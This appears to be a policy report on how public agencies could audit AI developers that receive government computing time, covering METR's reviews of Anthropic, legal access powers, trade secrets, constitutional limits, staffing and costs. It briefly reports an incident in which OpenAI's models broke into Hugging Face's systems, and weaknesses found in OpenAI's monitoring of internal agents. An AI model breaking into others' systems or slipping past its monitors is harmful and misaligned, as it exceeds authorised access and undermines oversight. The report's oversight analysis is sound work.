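A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor might find no violation if the award merely required "accurate" safety reports. The award could instead require the company to report the central estimate, the range around it, and any evidence that the company may have crossed a threshold. It should also specify how the company measures the quantity, because with estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, the choice of method can determine whether the company is over the threshold.

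When METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, it found a simpler problem. The summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since. An auditor should likewise report separately on whether a safety claim is true and whether the developer had good grounds for making it.

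#### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The assessment states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described this material as confidential and said it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

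A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He argued that reasons for not publishing material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

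### What a developer controls when access is voluntary

With Anthropic's consent, METR got more than the sample grant and research agreements would clearly give an auditor. It saw scores for models unknown to the public, talked to the people who built them, and published criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic seems to regard this arrangement as an example to follow in future. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

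Voluntary access has worked at other companies too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. An outsider querying OpenAI's public models could hardly have found them. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

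The developer still decides how much the auditor can examine. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. An agency that awards public compute might want this information most. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, although Brinsa notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations overall.

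The terms can improve when evaluators and the public push for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company made no redactions to that review. It redacted a great deal from the later assessment, but METR could say so openly. The second arrangement is better for readers, because under a veto the public might never learn that an unfavourable review existed.

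Evaluators who depend on consent also have a reason to be polite. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its criticism of the August report suggests that this didn't stop it, but a less established auditor with one large client might be more careful. (Independence is a wider problem, and depends on who hires and pays the auditor as well as on access.)

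An award can deal with most of this in advance. It should list the evidence the recipient must show, including records of how it divided the awarded compute, and allow changes to that list only with the agency's written agreement. It should also require two versions of the audit report. The agency would receive the full text under a duty of confidentiality, and the recipient could ask for redactions only in the public version. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest redacted reports for outsiders and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. If METR had been working under such terms, a government body would already hold the evidence that the Commons committee is now asking for.

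### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act takes the decision about access away from the developer. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide the technical documentation that the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating serious risks at European level from one of the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, which may help if it is short of staff.

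The developer must then provide access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording allows for more than black-box testing, but it doesn't mention the weights, and neither article expressly provides for interviews with staff. A drafter borrowing the wording should add both.

A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's officials must by law protect trade secrets, so a developer can't just give them the answer Anthropic gave the Commons committee, that the material is commercially sensitive.

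It is less certain whether these powers cover models that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act. The question became pressing in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal research model that the company had never released. An award can avoid the uncertainty by counting internal use as deployment.

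The powers are four months old, so a drafter has to judge them mainly by their text. The Commission asks for documents first and tests the model if they leave the question open. This order is worth copying because it spares a cooperative developer a costly inspection. But an award should also let the auditor go straight to testing when there is reason to think the documents are wrong. Even in Europe, the AI Act can't replace an access right. The hospital company's translation model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and the Commission can't use the Act's rules on safety testing to find out whether a recipient kept the particular promises it made in return for computing time.

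### A proposal to disclose AI's part in building new models

The United States has no federal equivalent of Articles 91 and 92. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower measure that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the measure would give the federal government a closer look at this practice while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers.

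A duty to disclose would help an auditor even if it carried no inspection power, because the company would have to put its claims in writing. An award could then let the auditor check the disclosure against the underlying data, much as paragraph (e) of the defense audit clause does for required reports.

The usefulness of such a disclosure would depend on the questions on the form. If one question was how much faster AI makes the company's researchers, Anthropic could truthfully have answered "about twelve times", based on its staff polls, when METR's estimate for the models themselves was about two. It would be better to request test scores that include unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa considers that date one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment, since a model can be helping with research long before the public hears of it. Developers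 would probably object to publishing such details for the same reason that Anthropic redacted them, so a confidential filing with a short public summary is more likely to work.

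## Trade secrets, security and constitutional limits on inspection

When an auditor asks for records, a developer may object that the inspection will leak trade secrets, attract thieves, expose customers or exceed the government's constitutional powers. Most of these objections are good reasons to control how the auditor works, but few justify refusing an inspection altogether.

### Trade secrets

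A hospital translation company's most valuable secret might be how it cleaned its training data. If an auditor leaks the method to a competitor, the company can't make it secret again. Federal law punishes such leaks, but it doesn't entitle a company to withhold the information from an auditor who has a right to see it.

Under the Trade Secrets Act (section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or confidential figures without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The prosecutor must prove that the employee knew a policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. An agency should therefore put its confidentiality rules in writing and mark the records those rules cover.

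The Act covers federal officers and employees and a few specific groups, but it does not generally cover outside auditors. So if the agency sends a consultancy to test the hospital model, each tester should sign a confidentiality agreement that the model's developer can enforce.

Developers may also worry that a competitor will use the Freedom of Information Act to get what the auditor collected. Exemption 4 of the Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to require proof that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. The stores kept those figures private, partly because competitors could use them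 to choose store sites, and the government had promised not to release them. The Court held that these two facts were enough to make the figures confidential.

The Court left open whether information is still confidential if the government never promised to keep it private, so an award should include that promise. The case also suggests that a company shouldn't rely on the agency to defend its secrets, because the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal after losing in the trial court, and a grocers' trade association had to take over the case. An award should require the agency to tell the recipient about any request for the recipient's records and give it time to go to court.

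Records that stay with a grant recipient generally fall outside the Freedom of Information Act, but the auditor's notes go back to the agency. If those notes describe a developer's secret data-cleaning method, the agency holds the trade secret and has to rely on Exemption 4 to protect it. The notes should record the auditor's conclusion and identify the file that supports it, without describing the method.

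An auditor who leaves evidence with the recipient needs a way to show later that nobody changed it. The recipient can store a sealed copy while the auditor keeps its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the method. It can't restore a deleted file, so the award must still require the recipient to keep the copy.

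### Security and ways to look without copying

Security is a better reason than trade secrecy for refusing to hand over copies. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model fit on a memory stick, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A vulnerability report that lists prompts that defeat those safeguards could be just as useful to an attacker. An agency that collected such material from a dozen developers would be a more attractive target than most of those developers.

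The auditor can usually answer the audit question without taking this material away.

| Method | How it works | What leaves the site | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site reading room | The auditor reads documents on the recipient's computer, which has no outside connection | Notes, after a check for secrets | The recipient may load only convenient documents |
| Supervised query | The auditor writes a test, and the recipient's staff run it on the real logs or weights while the auditor watches | The answer | Staff may run it on the wrong file |
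| Results-only release | The recipient sends scores or counts without the underlying data | The figures | The auditor can't recheck them alone |

To find out how much of the hospital company's computing time went into its coding assistant, the auditor could write a short program that measures the share of source code in each job's training data. A company engineer could run the program on the company's own machines and give the auditor only the job numbers and percentages, not the training data.

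Each weakness has a partial remedy. The auditor should choose documents from a full index, and can compare a file's hash with one recorded during training. To test a supervised query, the auditor can include a few jobs whose contents are already known and check whether the answers are correct. The recipient's security staff may check the auditor's notes for secrets but shouldn't be able to edit the conclusions.

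Vulnerabilities found during the audit need a separate rule. The auditor should tell the developer first, then tell the agency how serious the problem is and whether the developer has fixed it. The working attack can stay on the developer's premises.

### What usage logs reveal about customers

A translation log from a hospital could contain a patient's name, diagnosis and medication. Even a log with all the text removed would show how many letters each hospital translates, which would help a competitor decide where to send its sales staff. An auditor who has aggregated usage statistics normally doesn't need to read either kind of log.

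Totals can still reveal information about individual customers. If the company reports 41 hospital customers in March and 42 in April, and the number of translated letters rises by 9,000, anyone who knows which hospital joined can estimate its volume. The company can reduce this risk by rounding its figures, reporting quarterly and combining categories that contain only a few customers. If the auditor suspects serious misuse that totals wouldn't show, a reasonable next step would be to read a small random sample on site, with names removed.

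Sometimes the developer has no logs to show an auditor. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or directly observe how the Defense Department uses the model. An auditor would have to ask the department about that use.

### Consent to inspection in the contract

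The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that workplace safety inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant. But a company can consent to a search, and it can do so in advance by accepting a funding award whose terms allow inspection.

The leading case on contractual consent to inspection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zap v. United States* (1946). Zap, an aeronautical engineer, tested aircraft wings for the Navy under a contract that opened his accounts to "the Government and its representatives". He paid a test pilot about $2,500 but billed the Navy for $4,000. FBI agents working under the Navy's authority found the cheque in his books. The Court held that Zap had given up his claim to privacy in business documents related to his Navy contracts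 when he agreed to inspection to win the work.

Zap had protested when he returned from a trip and found the agents at work, but they continued with his employees' help. A recipient therefore probably can't withdraw its consent just by objecting. The Court also stressed that the agents came during business hours and used no force. If a recipient refuses entry, the agency would be wiser to go to court than to force its way in. *Zap* is a wartime case with three dissenters, and a drafter should check its later history before relying on it.

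Suppose an award gives a frontier developer computing time for one model and lets the agency inspect safety practices across the whole company. *Zap* supports inspecting the funded model's records but doesn't clearly support inspecting unrelated models, because Zap's consent covered only documents related to his contracts. The developer could expressly agree to broader inspection, but it is unsettled how far a court would enforce that consent.

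The cost of complying could also matter. In 2017 an administrative law judge considered a Labor Department demand for data about Google's employees. According to the law firm Constangy, the judge said a company doesn't give up its Fourth Amendment rights simply by taking a federal contract, and the department could ask only for relevant information that Google could produce without an unreasonable burden. Google estimated that one request, for notes from about 54,000 job interviews, would cost around $1 million, but the contract had brought in only $600,000. According to Constangy, the judge said the analysis might have been different for a $60 million contract.

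Google's own account, *Update on the Department of Labor Lawsuit* (Naughton, 2017), says the ruling also criticised the demands as "intrusive on employee privacy". The ruling was a recommended decision within the Labor Department, so it doesn't bind the courts. Still, a company-wide inspection would be much easier to defend under a very large award than under a three-month allocation of computing time.

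### A chance to object before a penalty

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this rule down five to four in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). It held that, without consent, an emergency or a similar exception, a business must be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Court reasoned that this review would make it harder for officers to use inspections as a pretext for harassment.

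The procedure can be quick, because an official can issue a subpoena on a simple form and a judge gets involved only if the business objects. If police think a hotel may alter its register, they can guard it until the hearing. In his dissent, Justice Scalia thought that such a limited check of a guest register was reasonable without a subpoena or the chance of a hearing.

The Court allows looser rules for inspecting "closely regulated" industries, but it recognised only four in 45 years, which EFF, a digital rights group, lists as alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards. AI development has nothing like their history of inspection, so an agency shouldn't count on this exception.

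If a recipient agreed to the inspection in its award, *Patel* may not apply, because the Court made an exception for consent. The question is harder when the two sides dispute what the recipient agreed to. If the frontier developer says it agreed only to inspection of the funded model, and the agency suspends its computing time for refusing a company-wide search, the developer could argue that it never consented to that search and never got a hearing. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as a search case or an ordinary contract dispute. The agency can easily avoid the problem by offering a hearing either way.

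### Conditions on speech outside the funded programme

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that funded work against HIV and AIDS. The law barred organisations from spending the money on promoting prostitution, and nobody challenged that condition. It also required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which applied to everything they did. The Court held that this second condition violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

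The government can attach conditions that define what it is paying for, and an organisation that dislikes them can usually decline the money. But the government can't use the money to control what the organisation says outside the programme. The Court admitted that the line "is hardly clear", because an agency can always describe its programme broadly enough to include the condition.

A duty to test the funded model and show the results falls fairly safely within the programme. A duty to declare support for the government's AI policy would resemble the condition that the Court struck down. The company-wide safety inspection falls between the two. It mostly concerns records and conduct, so the 2013 decision may not apply at all. But if the award also required the developer to publish safety statements about models the public didn't fund, the developer could argue that the agency was making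 it speak outside the programme. The inspection should exclude files about lobbying, press work and political advocacy, which an auditor doesn't need to judge a model's safety.

### Could an agency use inspection as punishment?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in 2026 suggests that developers have good reason to worry. The department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It then asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

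On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

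Two federal courts disagreed about the government's motive. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. Judge Rita Lin noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately afterwards, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the decision gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a critical supplier.

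The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September in a case about a "supply chain risk" designation under a different law. The majority found that the Department of War had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, during which the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. The third judge did not decide the speech question but thought the law didn't authorise the action. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

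The dispute concerned a contract term, not an audit, so it isn't direct evidence that officials abuse inspections. But in both courts' accounts, Anthropic's refusal of one term led to penalties well beyond that contract. A developer could reasonably fear the same response for refusing an auditor. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the appeals court's decision has left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

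The case also supports inspection. The department's four-page justification relied on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment. By the time of Lin's ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. A fair technical inspection, with a right of reply, could have established this before the government imposed any penalty.

There is less evidence that the government meant to favour a rival. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon only hours after the government punished Anthropic. The timing looks bad, but the department also needed another supplier. About two months later, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

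If an inspection helped a rival, it would probably be through leaked information. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Officials who see several competitors' unreleased work could do real damage with one careless remark about which company is ahead.

### Safeguards to write into the award

With a written scope, the recipient knows what it must show, and the auditor can prove that the recipient refused to show it. The notice should also explain why the agency chose this recipient. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court criticised the Los Angeles rule partly because it left officers free to decide which hotels to search. An agency that selects recipients by a published risk score, plus a few at random, is much harder to accuse of targeting a critic.

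The award should name the offices that may receive the results. Zap's contract admitted any government representative, and the records he opened to a Navy cost audit helped to convict him of fraud. An agency can't reasonably promise to ignore evidence of a crime, but it can state in advance where such evidence will go. The following wording combines these protections:

> Before an inspection, the auditor must give the recipient a written notice stating which models, promises, records and systems it will examine and why the agency selected the recipient. The recipient may object within five working days to a neutral decision-maker named in this award, who had no part in ordering the inspection and must rule within ten working days. Until the ruling, the recipient must preserve the disputed evidence and give the auditor a hash of each file, and the agency may not penalise the recipient for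 objecting. The auditor may use the information only to check compliance with this award and may share it only with the offices named here, except to refer evidence of a crime to the inspector general or to warn of an immediate danger to life. Anyone who takes part in the inspection must have no financial interest in a competing developer and may not work for one on related matters for two years. If the recipient refuses the inspection after losing its objection, the agency may use only the remedies listed in this award.

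The last sentence would stop the awarding agency from using a dispute over records to ban unrelated business. It wouldn't bind other parts of the government that act under their own legal powers, as the Defense Department did against Anthropic. A company facing such action would have to go to court, and Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling.

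## Whether public agencies have the staff and technical skill

A public body gains little from an access right if none of its staff can read a training log. In the United States, the offices with the strongest legal right to a funding recipient's records mostly employ accountants, investigators and lawyers. The government staff who test AI models work in other offices, and they usually need the developer's permission to start.

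### The skills an inspection team needs

Checking the hospital translation company would take five kinds of expertise. One person might cover two of them, but probably not more.

| Specialist | Task at the hospital company | Public bodies that employ such people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant | Matches the hours in the final report to logs and invoices | DCAA, GAO, inspectors general |
| Cluster engineer | Works out whether a "failed" job really crashed | National laboratories and other public computing centres |
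| Machine-learning researcher | Loads checkpoints and tests what they can do | AI institutes, national laboratories |
| Security specialist | Finds out who could have copied the weights | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, some inspectors general |
| Lawyer | Settles what the award entitles the team to see | Nearly every agency |

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) could supply an accountant. It says about a quarter of its employees hold a professional certification in fields such as accounting, fraud examination and information systems. An information-systems auditor can check who has a password to the company's storage, but that training doesn't teach anyone to tell an abandoned translation experiment from an early version of a coding assistant.

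The national laboratories are the best source of cluster engineers, but they also work closely with recipients. An Oak Ridge engineer who spent six months getting a company's jobs to run shouldn't judge whether the company used its computing hours properly. Someone from Argonne could do it instead. Most laboratory staff work for contractors, so they would have to sign confidentiality agreements like other outside auditors.

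### Who has the skill and who has the right

| Body | Size | Technical depth | Access to a recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Tests frontier models | By agreement with the developer |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Tests frontier models and builds testing tools | By agreement with the developer |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Some model specialists | Legal power under the AI Act |
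| GAO (US) | About $812 million and 3,500 staff in fiscal 2024 | A science and technology team | Legal right under most awards |
| National Science Foundation inspector general | About $24 million in fiscal 2024 | Mainly auditors and investigators | Legal right |
| Energy Department inspector general | About $86 million in fiscal 2024 | Mainly auditors and investigators | Legal right |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both the staff and the technical skill. But far fewer than 125 of its staff test models, because others write guidance and promote the use of AI in industry. It hires many of its technology specialists as contract agents on fixed EU pay scales.

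The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up its science and technology team in 2019 and published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021. Its staff can ask good questions about an award. But GAO works for Congress, so the agency that made the award can't simply order it to do an audit.

The two inspectors general also have many other duties. The Energy Department's office covers nuclear weapons sites and radioactive waste clean-up as well as supercomputers. President Trump removed that department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, which may make a successor less willing to challenge a company the administration favours.

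### CAISI's money and leadership

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, would be the natural federal agency to employ the machine-learning researchers. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US center for AI safety has about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overhead, $10 million would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computers.

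Congress may raise the amount. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The cap could matter as much as the funding for an inspection programme.

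CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

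By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An auditor has to be able to report unwelcome conclusions, and a center that no longer publishes its test results is poorly placed to do so. Some people think closeness to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money, and they may be right.

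The June 2026 executive order on frontier models assigns the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and gives CAISI no role. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. The order doesn't abolish CAISI's other testing, so it is unclear how much of its role the center has lost. Either way, a drafter should give inspection rights to "the agency or a technical body it designates" rather than to CAISI alone, so that the clause still works if the government reorganises again.

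### The British institute

Britain has built the strongest public testing team among those whose size is known. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

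AISI has lost senior people too. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Adam Beaumont was interim director in June, but by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Unlike CAISI, the institute has kept publishing through these changes.

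The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, which helps in a small field, but security vetting is slower. The institute tells applicants that clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain for the lower levels and ten for the highest. Not every role needs clearance, so a researcher who arrived from Canada last spring could start testing a translation model right away, but might not be allowed into a site that handles classified work.

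### Pay

Most US federal employees on the general pay scale can't earn more than $197,200 in 2026, though some agencies have special authority to pay experts more. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000. This pay combines a civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", and AISI also contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to a pension.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs with salaries above $300,000, plus shares. For a senior researcher, the shares can be worth far more than the salary.

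*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has attracted top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. AISI offers them early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and direct influence on policy. Inspections of publicly funded training would offer less of this, because much of the work would be reading developers' job logs and most of the results would be confidential.

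One of the safeguards suggested earlier also conflicts with the need to recruit skilled staff. It bars anyone who takes part in an inspection from working for a competing developer on related matters for two years. This protects the recipient's secrets, but a young researcher might reasonably refuse a job that pays half as much and restricts their next one. An agency could pay former inspectors part of a salary during the two years, or limit the ban to people who saw the most sensitive files. Rotating inspectors through AISI's or CAISI's ordinary research between inspections would also help.

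### Cuts and new hiring

The federal workforce cuts affected accountants, who had been the easiest specialists to find. The Defense Department's civilian workforce fell by about 78,375 people, or 9.9 percent, during 2025, according to a GAO report summarised by Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. More than 46,000 left through deferred resignation programmes. The department hired about 33,800 civilians that year, about 59,500 fewer than usual.

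The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) repeatedly asked for exemptions from the hiring freeze to recruit auditors, warning that having fewer could lead to more rule-breaking and financial losses. This is partly what any agency seeking staff would say, and DCAA still reported large savings in fiscal 2025. But the Government Accountability Office found that only one of 14 defense organisations it examined could document all the analysis the law requires before planned cuts, so it is unclear how much audit capacity the Defense Department lost.

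The June order also directed the government's personnel office to expand hiring through the US Tech Force by 1 August. When the programme began in December 2025, officials aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The expansion is for cybersecurity specialists, so it could fill one of the five places on an inspection team but would do little to fill the machine-learning places. The two-year terms are also short compared with an audit right that may last ten years. The Tech Force has partnerships with large technology companies, including AI developers, so an agency would have to check where each recruit had worked and hoped to work next.

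The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He named no members. Such a board could decide which developers deserve attention, but it couldn't inspect them without its own technical staff.

### Why a cost-audit budget does not fit

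The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) spends about 0.09 cents for each dollar it examines ($707.9 million divided by $788.4 billion). At that rate, an award of 10 million chip-hours worth $3 each, or $30 million of computing, would receive about $27,000 of auditing. DCAA's funding comes to about $187,000 per authorised employee, so $27,000 would pay for one person for seven or eight weeks.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency's funding per file understates the cost of an audit, because the agency closed many files with a short memo and may count the same project twice. Dividing its funding by the 9,527 reports and memos it issued gives a more realistic figure of about $74,000 each, which is still far too little to pay for a technical team.

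The following estimate is for one thorough inspection of a $30 million award.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant | 4 weeks at $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Lawyer | 3 weeks at $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Cluster engineer | 6 weeks at $9,000 | $54,000 |
| Two machine-learning researchers | 8 weeks each at $9,000 | $144,000 |
| Security specialist | 5 weeks at $9,000 | $45,000 |
| Computing for tests | 10,000 chip-hours at $3 | $30,000 |
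| Travel and secure equipment | Lump sum | $20,000 |
| Total | 34 weeks of staff time | $328,000 |

The weekly rates assume that an accountant or lawyer costs the government $200,000 a year and a technical specialist $360,000, including benefits and overhead, and that each spends 40 weeks a year on inspections. The specialist figure is roughly what someone at the federal pay ceiling might cost. The staff time is a guess. As a rough check, METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of staff time, but it covered a narrower question and didn't include testing the unreleased models.

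On these assumptions, the inspection costs about 1.1 percent of the award, or twelve times what DCAA's rate would provide. If the technical specialists cost twice as much, the total rises to $571,000.

The computing estimate could also be much too low. In July AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because cheap tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). That warning concerned cyberattacks, and a translation model should be cheaper to test. Ten times the computing would bring the total to $598,000 with the original salaries, or to $841,000 with the higher salaries, which is 2.8 percent of the award.

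A full inspection is harder to justify for a small award. The hospital company's million hours would be worth $3 million at the same price, so the $328,000 inspection would equal 11 percent of the award's value. A public body should probably spend a few days checking logs for most small recipients and reserve the full team for awards it selects by risk.

Fifteen full inspections a year would cost about $4.9 million and occupy about thirteen people, ten of them technical. The cost is half of CAISI's current budget, so CAISI couldn't add the inspections to its existing work. For a separate programme, the cost would be quite modest. The simplest way to pay for it would be to set aside 1 or 2 percent of the value of the awards before anyone receives computing time. One percent of the latest $159 million Genesis round would pay for nearly five inspections.

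Money set aside this way is also harder to cut once the training is over and the programme's managers have moved on to the next round.

### Good testers who need an invitation

The best evidence that governments can do the technical work comes from AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now run such tests with Inspect, AISI's free software. The department that runs AISI has an interest in praising it, but outside evaluators had no need to adopt its tools unless they were good.

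AISI did nearly all of this with the developers' consent, which proved unreliable in September. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the 22nd. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI the models until American agencies had finished their own tests. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

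In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed the lack of a legal power to demand access among ten gaps in British policy.

For public compute awards, a lack of access is easier to fix than a lack of skill would be, because the terms of the award can require developers to give access. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversees the AI Security Institute and is responsible for the programme behind Isambard-AI, so it could probably include access for the institute in the terms for computing time there without a new law. In the United States, an awarding agency could name staff from the Center for AI Standards and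 Innovation as its authorised representatives, if the center can spare them.

It is less certain that good model testers would make good auditors of an award. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is close to what the machine-learning researcher would do at the hospital company, but it involves little of the work of tracing 150,000 missing hours through job names, restarts and half-deleted checkpoints. AISI's record therefore suggests that a public body could do some of the work of an inspection. A public body should run a trial inspection on a willing recipient before relying on its ability to do the rest.

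### AI tools as assistants

AI can save time reviewing the records. A model can read ten thousand configuration files overnight, match them to the scheduler's job numbers and list the jobs whose data looks like source code. A person can then check the list.

If AI halved the time the accountant and the cluster engineer need, the estimate above would fall by only $37,000, or about 11 percent. Most of the cost is for the researchers and the security specialist, who spend much of their time deciding what the evidence means.

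AI can help agencies decide whether a company has met the terms of its award when the award sets a clear criterion. An agency could use a model to find that a company's translators checked 1,400 letters when the award required 2,000. If the award requires only "adequate" testing, a model can still produce an assessment, but at least two qualified people should review any finding that depends on such a vague term.

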